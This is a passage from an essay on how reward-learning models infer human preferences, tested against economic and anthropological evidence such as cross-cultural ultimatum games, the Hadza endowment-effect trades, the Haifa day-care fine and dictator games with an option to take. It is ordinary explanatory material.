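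3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Each weight of silver therefore needs a fraction of its own.
4. There are more possible weights of silver than there are fractions. This contradicts step 3, so U cannot exist.

Cattle come in whole numbers, which lets the owner escape Debreu's result. If C is the number of cattle and F the amount of food, the function

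U = C + F / (1 + F)

gives the right order for every pair, because the food term never reaches 1 and so can never make up for a missing cow.

But the Boltzmann rule depends on the size of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Under this function, a cow with no food has a utility of 1, and 100 units of food with no cow has a utility of 0.99. With β at 1, the model predicts that the owner keeps the cow only 50.2% of the time. Multiplying the cattle term by 10 raises this to over 99.9%, but the model still predicts that the same owner, choosing between 50 and 100 units of food, takes the larger amount only about half the time.

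A learner can't fix this by raising food's value per unit if that value stays the same for every unit. If every ten extra units add 1 to the log-odds, as in the cattle example, enough food will outweigh any finite value for the cow. Giving food a constant positive value per unit therefore builds into a Boltzmann learner the assumption that every owner would trade the cow for enough food.

### Can the standard model absorb the criticism?

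Elardo and Campbell hold that the standard model cannot accommodate the substantivists' criticisms. They list three ideas that the substantivists rejected: that the model's axioms of choice under scarcity apply to every economy, that people choose in isolation, and that they choose selfishly.

Whether Elardo and Campbell are right depends on how much the standard model includes. They have a good case against its narrowest textbook form, in which a consumer cares only about his or her own goods, not about other people's welfare or approval. Reward learning starts from a broader form, in which utility can depend on other people's earnings, as it did for Andreoni and Miller's students, and the state can include the partner, the debt and what the neighbours will think.

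The criticism of the axioms has more force. Economists usually assume that preferences are complete and continuous, where continuity means that tiny changes in a bundle do not reverse a clear preference. Preferences that leave some options incomparable violate completeness. Lexicographic preferences over divisible goods violate continuity, because the smallest gain in the more important good outweighs any amount of the other. Adding more information to the state does not repair either violation. Someone who demands a very high price for a good violates neither axiom, and a rule that removes an option can be modeled as a constraint, like a budget.

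Elardo and Campbell's argument therefore holds against reward learning only when people's preferences are incomplete or lexicographic. The Tiv spheres are a weak example, since a high price or a rule with exceptions explains them at least as well. Better evidence comes from experiments on individual choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2023 as showing that some people's preferences are incomplete, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

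### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

One alternative is a vector-valued reward, which gives each outcome a separate score for each kind of value and does not add the scores up in advance. Selling a cow for 200 units of food might score +200 for food and −1 for standing, while keeping it scores 0 for both. Neither option is better on both counts, so the scores alone do not rank them. They do rank selling for 210 units above selling for 200. The model can therefore represent an owner who has clear preferences about food but cannot weigh it against standing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call an unranked pair of this kind a preferential gap, and count it as an advantage that the model makes hard choices explicit.

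People still have to act, so they also propose a model of decisions in three stages:

- **Evaluate:** The person judges the options separately by each value that matters, such as food and standing.
- **Commensurate:** The person combines these judgments into a ranking as far as the situation allows, and may leave some pairs unranked.
- **Decide:** The person chooses an action that fits the ranking.

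In the middle stage, people can weigh the values at a fixed rate, which produces an ordinary utility function. They can also give one value strict priority over another, as in a lexicographic ordering, or keep one value within limits while maximizing another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not think people go through all the stages every time, since habit can store the results of earlier comparisons.

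The version with limits suits the Tiv cattle owner fairly well. Suppose the household needs 50 units of food to last until the harvest, and the owner keeps the cow as long as there is enough to eat. The owner refuses an offer of 200 units when the household has 60 in store, but accepts 30 when it has only 20 and no help from relatives. The earlier learner, which had seen only refusals in good years, would wrongly expect a sale at 200 units and a refusal at 30.

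Most of this improvement comes from recording how much food the household has. A single score can do nearly as well if it uses the same information, for example

U = 12 × cattle − (shortfall of food below 50)

If the owner has 60 units of food stored, more food adds no value, so the owner keeps the cow. If the owner has only 20, an offer of 30 units removes a shortfall worth 30, which is more than the cow's value of 12, so the owner sells. Separate scores are necessary only if some comparisons are never settled. Even when they aren't necessary, they may be easier to transfer to a new setting, because a designer can change the limit on food without relearning how the owner values cattle.

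The extra flexibility makes learning harder, because the learner now has to infer from a refusal what the owner values, how the owner combines those values, and when the owner is willing to compare them at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may not contain enough information. They suggest supplying some of what is missing with language models, which have learned from text how people apply words such as "helpful". For the Tiv, this would mean knowing that *yiagh* refers to market goods and *shagba* to matters of prestige. A learner could use such words to infer which goods belong together, but not how hungry an owner must be before selling a cow.

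The three-stage model can become as empty as the formalists' explanations if its designer chooses the form of the middle stage after seeing the behaviour. To test the model, the designer would have to predict how short of food a household must be before the owner sells, and then check that prediction in the next bad year.

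## What did economic games in small-scale societies show?

An experimenter can test whether a cattle owner would sell for an enormous amount of food by making the offer, while an ethnographer has to wait for somebody else to make it. Economists had been testing people's choices with offers of money for years, but almost always with university students, who behaved much the same in Pittsburgh, Tokyo and Jerusalem. In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, were far less generous in a bargaining game than those students had been.

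Twelve field researchers took the same kind of game to 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries to find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results. Three of the groups were foragers, six were slash-and-burn farmers, four were herders, and two were settled farmers.

### Three games for money

The researchers ran the ultimatum game in every society, with 564 pairs in all. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, but if not, neither gets anything. The dictator game, played in three societies, is the same except that the responder can't refuse.

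In the public goods game, players privately put money into a common fund. The researcher increases the fund by 50% or doubles it, then divides it equally among the players. With four players and a doubled fund, a player gets back only half a coin for each coin they put in, so a player who wants only money puts in nothing.

Players did not know whom they were paired with, played once, and in most places divided a sum worth at least a day's wages. If all players wanted only money and knew this about one another, responders in the ultimatum game would accept any positive offer, and proposers would offer the smallest amount possible. Students instead typically offer 40 to 45% of the sum and refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

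The small-scale societies varied much more than the students. The team used the rankings in the last two columns, where higher numbers mean more, to explain the offers.

| Society | Mean offer | Offers refused | Payoffs to cooperation | Market integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | – | 7 | 9 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 6 | 5 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 | 2 | 9.25 |
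| Shona, Zimbabwe | 44% | 9 of 118 | 1 | 10 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Achuar, Ecuador | 43% | 2 of 15 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Sangu, Tanzania | 41% | 6 of 40 | 5 | 6.5–6.75 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 | 5 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Kazakhs, Mongolia | 36% | 0 of 10 | 2 | 9.25 |
| Torguud, Mongolia | 35% | 1 of 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Mapuche, Chile | 34% | 2 of 31 | 2 | 4 |
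| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 | 1 | 2 |

The table gives no refusals for Lamalera because the researcher there showed responders invented offers.

### What a reward that rises with money can fit

A reward learner's assumption that a player's reward rises with the player's own winnings, and depends on nothing else, fits responders in about half of the societies. For example, nearly half of the Tsimane proposers offered 30% or less, and no responder rejected those offers. Machiguenga responders rejected only one offer, although three-quarters of the offers they received were below 30%.

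The Hadza, who refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less, are harder to fit. The Boltzmann rule can treat these refusals as mistakes, because it allows a player who wants only money to refuse a positive offer up to half the time. But it then predicts too many refusals of higher offers. If all the low offers were exactly 20%, the log-odds of accepting one were ln(12/9), or about 0.29. An offer of 50% is two and a half times as large, so its log-odds would be about 0.72, and responders would still refuse it 33% of the time. Hadza responders refused only 4 of the 34 offers above 20%, or 12%. The sample is small, but these results suggest that low offers offended people.

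A small change to the reward function fixes this. The responder now loses half a point of utility for every point by which the proposer comes out ahead. An offer of 20 points out of 100 is then worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, which is worse than the zero from refusing, while an offer of 40 is worth 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30. Economists have explained most student behaviour by adding social preferences of this kind.

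Proposers' behavior is harder to interpret, because a high offer may come from generosity or from fear of refusal. Henrich and colleagues estimated which offer would have earned the most in each society, given how often responders there refused. Hadza proposers and Sangu farmers offered close to that amount, while proposers elsewhere mostly offered more. Risk aversion doesn't explain this well. Even the Shona, the mildest case, would have to be cautious enough to take four cents over a gamble worth $4.50 on average. When the researchers tested the Mapuche and the Sangu directly, both groups liked risk.

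Pessimism about rejection can explain the average offers in six groups, including the Machiguenga and the Orma. Each average was just above the highest offer that a very pessimistic proposer might expect a responder to refuse. A reward function that rises only with money can therefore also fit these offers, if the learner assumes that proposers were pessimistic enough. Ultimatum offers alone cannot show which explanation is right.

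Recipients in the dictator game cannot refuse an offer, but the Orma still gave 31%, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. These amounts were between 60 and 86% of what each group offered in the ultimatum game, so fear of refusal explains only part of their ultimatum game offers. Contributions in the public goods games were also inconsistent with a reward based on money alone. Even the Machiguenga, the least generous group, contributed 22% on average, and almost everyone in the other small-scale societies contributed something.

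These results reject the assumption that people are selfish, but they don't reject utility maximization, and the team did not think they did. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001), a short early report, advises economists to keep the "rational-actor framework" and change what they assume people want. In a commentary printed with the article by Henrich and colleagues, the economist Ken Binmore complained that even this overstated the importance of the findings, because orthodox theory has never required people to be selfish, only consistent.

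Each proposer made only one offer, and some utility function fits any single choice, so the study could hardly have shown that people were inconsistent. Unlike Andreoni and Miller's students, the players did not make enough choices to contradict themselves, which leaves open whether a utility function would fit each player across several choices.

### Unwanted gifts and a village collection

Many Au and Gnau proposers in Papua New Guinea offered more than half, and responders refused these offers nearly as often as low ones. Students almost never behave this way. A reward that rises with money cannot fit this pattern of refusals at any value of β, because it always makes larger offers less likely to be refused.

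Adding a dislike of unequal shares doesn't help much to explain why someone would refuse 60 points out of 100. A responder who accepts ends up 20 points ahead of the proposer. For refusing to be better, each of those 20 points would have to reduce the responder's utility by more than 3 points. A person like that would happily throw money away just to have no more than a neighbour, which is hard to believe.

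Henrich and colleagues offer a better explanation, based on local custom. In Au and Gnau villages, accepting a gift, even an unrequested one, creates a strong obligation to repay it. The giver can demand repayment at a bad time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support, and people with unpaid debts have lower standing, so people there often turn down large gifts. A reward function can represent this by subtracting a penalty for the debt from the value of the money, with the penalty growing faster than the gift.

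But the game created no debt, since responders did not know who had made the offer. They may have doubted that it was anonymous, or disliked receiving a large gift regardless of its consequences. A researcher could learn more by letting a lottery choose the split. Responders who objected to unequal shares would still refuse the money, but those who objected to owing a giver should take it.

The ethnographers proposed the debt explanation after they knew how people had played. The Orma, herders in Kenya, provide firmer evidence that people carried over rules from daily life, because they made the connection themselves. When they heard the rules of the public goods game, they recognized it as a *harambee*, the collection a village takes up to build a school or a road, and began calling it "the harambee game". They contributed 58% on average, and a quarter of them put in everything.

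The Orma also expect richer households to give more to a harambee. Richer players did put more into the public goods game, but wealth made no difference to offers in the ultimatum game, which the Orma did not connect with the harambee. A general taste for generosity would not produce this difference. However, only 24 people played the public goods game, and the team tested for an effect of wealth in twelve sets of data and found it only in this one. With twelve tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. The result is more believable because it appeared in the game where Orma custom would lead us to expect it.

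If the Orma did play by the rules of the harambee, a learner that fitted one reward function over money to both games would get both wrong. It would need to account for which everyday situation the players thought they were in. People outside markets also differ in the situations they draw on. The Aché and the Hadza, for example, both forage and share meat. An Aché hunter leaves his kill outside the camp for others to find and avoids boasting, and Aché proposers mostly offered 40% or half. Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into camp, and they share largely because they fear gossip and ostracism. Their low offers and frequent refusals fit that description.

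### Market integration and generosity to strangers

Dalton had argued that markets push people to pursue their own material gain. On that view, players from societies with more buying and selling should have come closest to economic man. The opposite happened. Henrich and colleagues explained the average offer in each society with two rankings. The first was the payoff to cooperation, meaning how much people's living depends on working with others outside the immediate family. It was lowest for groups like the Machiguenga, whose families work almost alone, and highest for the whale hunters of Lamalera, who need large crews. The second was market integration. The fitted equation was

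mean offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × payoff to cooperation + 1.2 × market integration

Both effects were statistically significant, and together they accounted for 47% of the variation between societies. The equation predicts 52% for Lamalera, where the average offer was 58%, and 34% for the Machiguenga, who offered 26%. It is inaccurate for the Achuar and Quichua of Ecuador, who live side by side and often intermarry. It predicts 31% for both, but the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%, even though proposers from both groups faced the same mix of responders.

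The decimals make the market ranking look more precise than it is. The researchers ranked the groups by standing in a line, comparing the group each had studied with those of their neighbours, and swapping places until the order was settled. They then averaged the market ranks with ranks for settlement size and political complexity, because the three were closely correlated. The market ranks also had a correlation of 0.93 with how often people deal with strangers anonymously. So the equation cannot separate the effect of buying and selling from the effect of living in a large society among many strangers.

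Within societies, the link mostly disappeared. In six of the groups, people who worked for wages made no larger ultimatum offers than their neighbours. The Orma were the only clear exception. Among the Tsimane, the researchers compared five villages at different distances from the nearest market town. Offers varied by village but not with distance from the town. These results count against the idea that people learn fairness from their own trading, and are compatible with the team's view that people pick up shared rules from their community as they grow up.

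Even if the equation were exactly right, a reward learner could not use it to predict individuals' offers well. A proposer's society accounted for only about 12% of the variation in offers, and age, sex, schooling and wealth did not consistently account for any of the rest.

In a later essay on whether markets make people fair, Henrich suggests that the two might go together because trade needs trust between people who may never meet again. In small-scale societies, Henrich adds, people can keep a good reputation by treating kin, regular partners and superiors as custom requires. The games measured only how people treat an anonymous partner. A Machiguenga farmer who offers a stranger 15% may be very generous at home, and a learner that treated the offer as a measure of general generosity would badly misjudge that farmer.

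### What do anonymous cash games measure?

Binmore was one of many scholars who commented on the study when it appeared. Several of the others doubted that the offers revealed preferences at all. Gerd and Thalia Gigerenzer pointed out that the game has a third player, the researcher, who supplies the money and watches what happens to it. Players are anonymous to each other but not to the researcher, and a responder who refuses an offer in effect returns the money to the researcher. Proposers might be trying to look generous to a researcher they have known for years.

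Henrich and colleagues had two pieces of evidence against this. Henrich had run the same game with graduate students he knew at the University of California, Los Angeles, and they offered 48%, about what students offer when a stranger runs the game. And across the societies, offers did not depend on how long the researcher had lived there. Neither check rules out the problem in a village, where an outsider with cash stands out far more than on a campus.

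Christophe Heintz argued that people have habits for dealing with others that serve them well in daily life, where reputation matters, but lose them money in anonymous one-shot games. On this account, a proposer may offer half without wanting the other player to have it. A learner then faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because a generous reward function with a competent planner and a selfish one with a habit-bound planner can predict the same offer. The two models would predict different offers from people who had played often enough to change their habits. Binmore cited public goods experiments in which about 90% of students ended up contributing nothing after playing repeatedly with new partners.

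Randolph Grace and Simon Kemp questioned whether offers in the ultimatum game predict anything outside it. They compared earlier experiments in large countries and found that responders rejected offers more often where governments spent more on health and pensions, with a correlation of about 0.5. They could explain this by saying that people who are used to good treatment reject bad offers, but admitted that they could have explained the opposite result too.

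Small samples and varying procedures add to the uncertainty. Only ten pairs of Kazakhs and ten pairs of Torguud played, and the regression had little more than one data point per society. Players in Lamalera divided cigarettes to avoid the appearance of gambling. The researcher among the Aché explained the game by comparing it to dividing the fat of a hunted animal, which may have invited the even splits that followed. But procedures cannot explain all the differences between societies, since the same researcher used the same rules with the Achuar and the Quichua and got very different offers.

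Terence Burnham and Robert Kurzban raised the most serious objection to the market result, which is that the study cannot show that markets cause generosity because nobody can assign people to societies at random. Fair dealing with strangers may make markets possible, or something else may produce both.

### Later evidence on market exposure

A second round of experiments addressed some of these objections. Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, studied 15 populations. Instead of relying on researchers' rankings, they measured the percentage of calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. They added a game in which an onlooker could pay to punish an unfair division. People in populations that bought more of their food again made fairer offers. Belonging to a world religion was associated with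 fairness on some measures, and larger communities punished unfairness more. The better measure makes it much less likely that the first result came from the researchers' impressions, but the finding is still a correlation.

Later studies have compared people who have more in common. In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023) ran experiments in which 543 people in 13 Greenland villages could gain by breaking a rule. Some residents of these villages live by the market and others largely by subsistence. Market participants behaved more morally towards anonymous others and treated outsiders and fellow villagers alike, while non-participants behaved more morally towards fellow villagers than towards outsiders. Because both groups live in the same villages, differences between villages cannot explain the result. Other differences between the groups might,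 since people chose or inherited their livelihoods.

A learner could therefore ignore who the partner is when it models the market participants, but would need to include this when it models their neighbours who hunt and fish for a living. On this evidence, market exposure changes which features a learner needs. The evidence gives no reason to think that a utility function fits only one of the groups.

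Two other studies from 2023 support the same conclusion with very different data. Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, analysed the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that those with money and trade between communities told more stories featuring trust, helpfulness and moral rules that apply to everyone. But stories may express ideals that people don't live up to. Schilpzand and de Jong (2023), in *Do market societies undermine civic morality*, used surveys and found that when market activity in a region or country rose, its people's respect for public rules and the common good tended to rise too. Enke, writing for the IMF (2025), also traces moral differences to kinship, and links looser family networks to more equal treatment of strangers. The effects of kinship and markets may be hard to separate in the historical data.

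Some features of markets can be randomly assigned. Chen and Reinhart (2024), in *Markets and Morality*, hired workers in several countries and paid them either individually or by tournament, in which workers compete for pay. In low-income countries, tournament pay strengthened people's commitment to moral duties, especially towards outsiders. It also raised charitable donations by productive workers and lowered donations by less productive ones. So at least one feature of markets can change how people treat others, though competing for pay is only a small part of living in a market economy.

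### The Hadza trades

These studies all concern how people treat others. An experiment with the Hadza tested a different part of the standard model, the assumption that owning something should not change how much a person wants it. In most studies, people want something more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. In a classic experiment, about 90% of students given a coffee mug refused to swap it for a chocolate bar, and a similar share of those given the chocolate refused to swap it for the mug.

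Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, offered 91 Hadza adults similar swaps. Each person received one of two packets of biscuits at random and could exchange it for the other, then did the same with two lighters. If ownership makes no difference, people should swap about half the time, because about half will have received the item they like less. People swapped 53% of the time in camps far from the market village of Mangola, but 25% of the time in camps near it, where tourists come to watch hunts and buy bows.

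The people with the least exposure to markets therefore came closer to the standard model, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it describes only market societies. Coren Apicella, who ran the experiment, told the University of Pennsylvania's news service that the result made these hunter-gatherers "more rational than the average Western consumer" (Lerner, 2013, *Penn researchers test economic theory among hunter gatherers*). The data don't establish this, because people who don't care which lighter they get, and choose at random, also swap half the time. The result shows no bias towards one's own things, but it doesn't show that people had stable preferences between the items.

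It is also unclear what caused the difference. Apicella and colleagues warn against attributing it to markets, because the camps near Mangola had also been exposed to new goods, wages and foreign visitors. They consider it unlikely that more possessive people had moved there, since only about 4% of the social ties they examined crossed between the camps near Mangola and those on the far side of the lake. But the comparison covers only eight camps, and the difference is only marginally significant after controlling for distance from the village. Apicella also suggested that everyone might feel the effect but that social pressure might hide it in the isolated camps, where others will demand any surplus.

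The items may also have meant different things in the two places. According to the *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2013), Apicella gave them as parting gifts on the last day in each camp. Someone used to tourists may have thought it rude to exchange a present.

More market experience does not always strengthen the endowment effect. Apicella and colleagues cite a study in which highly experienced sports card traders did not show it. The effect may appear when people start to buy and sell and fade when they do so for a living, but nobody has followed the same people through both stages.

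The bias near Mangola is a systematic error that the Boltzmann rule leaves out. People there kept what they had three times as often as they swapped it, so owning an item added about 1.1 to the log-odds of choosing it. A reward learner that ignored ownership would infer that people preferred whichever lighter they had been given at random, and would predict that they would choose the same one in a shop. It would be less likely to make this mistake in the isolated camps.

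## Do the same people choose differently when a favour becomes a purchase?

The Hadza who live near Mangola and those who live far from it are different people with different histories, so a reward learner could fit a separate reward function to each group. But this would not help if the same person follows different rules depending on whether a request looks like a favour or a purchase.

### A price for lateness

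*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a field study in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The parents' contract mentioned no penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels, or just under $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, these centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

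| Centres | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents came late about twice as often once they had to pay a fine for it, and they did not return to their earlier level of lateness when the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first, about information, is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. On this account, they took the fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. The second, about norms, is that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy as often as they liked.

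Gneezy and Rustichini could not decide between the norm explanation and the information explanation. The norm explanation does not easily account for the last four weeks, when the teacher's time was free again and should have gone back to being a favour. To explain those weeks, they add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that they now have three norms for three facts. The information explanation accounts for those weeks more easily, since parents would not forget what they had learned.

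In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) report the same result from another 18-week trial in ten centres. This time they recorded each family's lateness and found that it rose most among families who had often been late before the fine.

*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studies Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pickups then fell from about 159 a month to 96, the opposite of what happened in Haifa. The town had consulted parents beforehand and had stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Asnières differed from Haifa in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered. The threat of exclusion fits the information explanation,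 because parents in Asnières had no reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen. In online surveys, too, people who imagined a day-care fine expected it to reduce lateness.

### Small payments for help

Small rewards can also worsen performance. Gneezy and Rustichini describe an experiment in which everyone received 60 shekels for attempting 50 IQ test questions. People who earned an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who were offered no extra pay.

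In *Effort for Payment* (2004), Heyman and Ariely proposed that people doing a favour work as hard as they can whatever they receive, whereas people working for money match their effort to the pay. They asked 159 students to drag circles across a computer screen for three minutes. Students who received 10 cents dragged fewer circles than those who received nothing, and those who received $4 dragged about as many as the unpaid students. Five jellybeans did not reduce effort, and half a pound did not significantly increase it. Heyman and Ariely reported similar results from a survey about helping to load a sofa into a van and from an experiment with number puzzles. In both, sweets with a stated price seemed to work like cash.

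These results are now in doubt. In *Expression of Concern*, Bauer and Ariely (2021), the journal's editor and one of the article's original authors, list 13 mismatches between the reported test statistics and their p-values. If the recalculated values are right, six results lose their statistical significance, three in the sofa survey and three in the puzzle experiment, but none in the circle-dragging experiment. Ariely could not find the original data. Francis (2023) estimated the missing numbers from the published graphs and concluded that the original p-values might be valid, although this required some unusual group sizes.

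Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help*, repeated the sofa survey with much larger samples. They first asked 2,203 Americans to rate, from 1 to 11, how likely the average person would be to help. Each participant saw only one offer. Offering 50 cents lowered the average rating to 3.63, from 6.15 when the request did not mention payment, while offering $5 raised it to 7.15. But the rating also rose with the size of a chocolate gift, from 5.14 to 6.31, and putting a price on the chocolate did not make it work like cash.

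Then 999 British participants each rated all the offers, and the drop disappeared. They rated the unpaid request 5.15 and the 50-cent offer 5.35. They may have noticed that 50 cents is more than nothing, especially as they always saw the unpaid request first. Whatever the reason, a learner trained on data from people who see the offers together could miss an effect that appears when people see one offer at a time. Both surveys measured what people expect others to do, which may differ from what people would do if asked to help with a real sofa.

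### Games with an option to take

Changing the available options can change behaviour even when nobody mentions a price. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave each student in a pair $5 and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5. In some versions, the dictator could take money from the partner as well as give it.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
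|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both had earned their money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The Boltzmann rule cannot explain the drop from 71% to 35%. Under that rule, a new option takes the same fraction of choices from each existing option, so giving could halve only if about half the dictators took the dollar. List's averages imply that no more than a third did. Assuming that people differ in their preferences makes the drop even harder to explain, because those who took the dollar should mostly have been people who would otherwise have kept everything.

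Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, tested this more directly. Dictators had £10 and their partners had £5. In one version, dictators could give up to £3, and 17 of 31 gave something. In the other, they could take up to £3 but could not give. Anyone who finds a split of £10 to £5 too selfish should take nothing in the second version, but only 5 of 29 dictators took nothing. The effect was weaker in an experiment where taking made up a small part of the list of options. The number who gave fell from 23 of 33 to 15 of 32, which was significant only at the 10% level.

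Bardsley suggests that people may judge an action's kindness against the meanest one available, so taking £1 looks kind when they could have taken £3. But he thinks it more likely that students were responding to cues about the experiment's purpose. If the only alternative to doing nothing is to give, the game seems to be about giving. This also limits what we can conclude from the consistency of Andreoni and Miller's students, who faced many prices of giving but never had a chance to take.

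### A trust game with a name

Cronk varied the name of a game while keeping its options the same. In each of 50 pairs of Maasai men, both players started with 100 shillings, about a day's wage. The first could send the second any part of his money, Cronk tripled the amount sent, and the second could send back as much as he liked. Half the pairs also heard the sentence "This is an osotua game", which invoked the Maasai custom of giving according to need.

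With the label, first players sent 31% of their money instead of 38%, and expected 64 shillings back instead of 90. Second players returned 26% of what they had instead of 33%. In the labelled games, second players also returned a larger share when they had received less, a pattern that did not appear in the unlabelled games. Cronk's explanation is that the label turned the players' attention from investment to need, and a partner who sends little may have little to spare. A learner given only the averages would miss this pattern and might conclude that the label made people less trusting and less generous.

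The study was small, and the drop in what first players sent was not statistically significant. Cronk also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant difference in the expected direction. Like most of these experiments, the study compared different people, randomly assigned to groups, so it shows how a frame changes people's behaviour on average. The Haifa study is better evidence about individuals, because it followed the same families.

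### Four models of a relationship

Fiske's theory of four kinds of relationship, from communal sharing to market pricing, is one explanation for these results, and Heyman and Ariely used it to design their experiments. According to Fiske, the same two people can move from one kind of relationship to another. A child may wash the dishes because everyone in the family pitches in, because a parent gives an order, or because the child's allowance depends on it. Extra money should affect the dishwashing mainly in the last case.

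The theory fits the norm explanation of the day-care fine, in which a favour becomes a purchase. It also fits the Maasai games, where the label replaced something like an investment with something closer to communal sharing. It helps much less to explain the taking games, because the players were strangers dividing cash in every version.

Fiske's theory also describes a change of frame better than it predicts one. Heyman and Ariely expected a price tag to turn a gift into a payment, but Imada and colleagues found little sign of this. Asnières charged parents by the length of the delay, as a babysitter would, and lateness fell. A reward-learning model would need to represent which cues change the relationship and how long the change lasts.

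### Using a reward in another frame

Changing the frame from a favour to a purchase breaks the assumption that the reward function stays constant. An average Haifa centre with the fine had about 34 children, each picked up five times a week, for a total of 168 weekly pickups. Parents were late for roughly 4.8% of these before the fine, 9.7% during it and 11.1% afterwards. A learner trained on the same parents' shopping choices would infer that they prefer to keep their money, and would predict that the fine would push lateness below 4.8%.

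Suppose an engineer then retrains the learner on the weeks with the fine, adding the size of the fine as the only new input. The log-odds of being late rose by about 0.77, so the learner estimates that every 10 shekels of fine makes lateness more attractive by that amount. The retrained model fits both periods in its data, but its predictions fail as soon as the fine changes. It predicts that parents would be late 99% of the time if the fine were 100 shekels, and that lateness will return to 4.8% when the fine ends.

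### Which mistakes about the options do harm?

The taking games also break the assumption that the learner knows what a person could have chosen. In List's version with earned money, two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took. A learner that didn't know taking was possible would infer that they had made the most selfish choice available, when in fact they had passed up a chance to take $5.

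Freedman and colleagues simulated mistakes of this kind with a learner that watches someone cross a grid containing patches of lava. They measured regret, which is how much worse the learner then acts, judged by the person's true reward, than it would have if given the person's real options. Negative regret means the mistake helped. In the table, "the best option" means the best one on either the person's list or the learner's.

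| Could the person choose the best option? | The learner's list of options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

Most mistakes did no harm, and the median regret was zero in every row. The regrets in the first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. When a person would make the same choice from either of two lists, whatever the learner loses by assuming the second list when the first is true, it gains by assuming the first when the second is true. The average loss is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely.

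The proof requires the person to make the same choice from either set of options, but the dictators in List's experiment did not. Most gave when they could only give, but few did when they could also take. The proof therefore does not cover the hidden option to take.

The last row contains the dangerous mistakes. For example, a woman's brother asks her for a loan. As his sister she cannot refuse, and her real options are to lend 500 euros or 2,000. She would rather keep her money, so she lends 500. If the learner's model lists her options as refusing, lending 100 or lending 500, she has made the most expensive choice on the list, and the learner infers that she likes parting with money. In the simulations, such mistakes led the learner to infer that a person who hated lava was looking for it.

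Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a long list of options when in doubt. If the list included the loan of 2,000, the learner would infer that the woman had avoided something more expensive, but it would still wrongly assume that she could have refused. These figures come from small artificial worlds with mostly random lists of options, so they show which mistakes can be serious but not how common those mistakes are among real families.

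### Adding the frame to the state

A defender of reward learning can reply that the frame belongs in the state, along with the partner and the debt. A single reward function could then give money more weight in a purchase than in a favour. This helps if the learner can identify the frame without using the choices it has to predict.

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found a way to do this for dictator games. They had people judge how appropriate each action was, in a game that rewarded them for agreeing with one another. They then modelled a dictator's utility as roughly

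U = value of the money kept + γ × appropriateness of the action

where γ is the weight that a person puts on acting appropriately. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 and γ is 2. When dictators can only give, judges might rate keeping everything at −0.5 and giving a dollar at 0.5. Giving then gains 2 in appropriateness and costs 1 in money, so the dictator gives. When dictators can also take, judges might rate keeping everything at 0.4 and giving a dollar at 0.7. Giving now gains only 0.6, and the dictator keeps the dollar.

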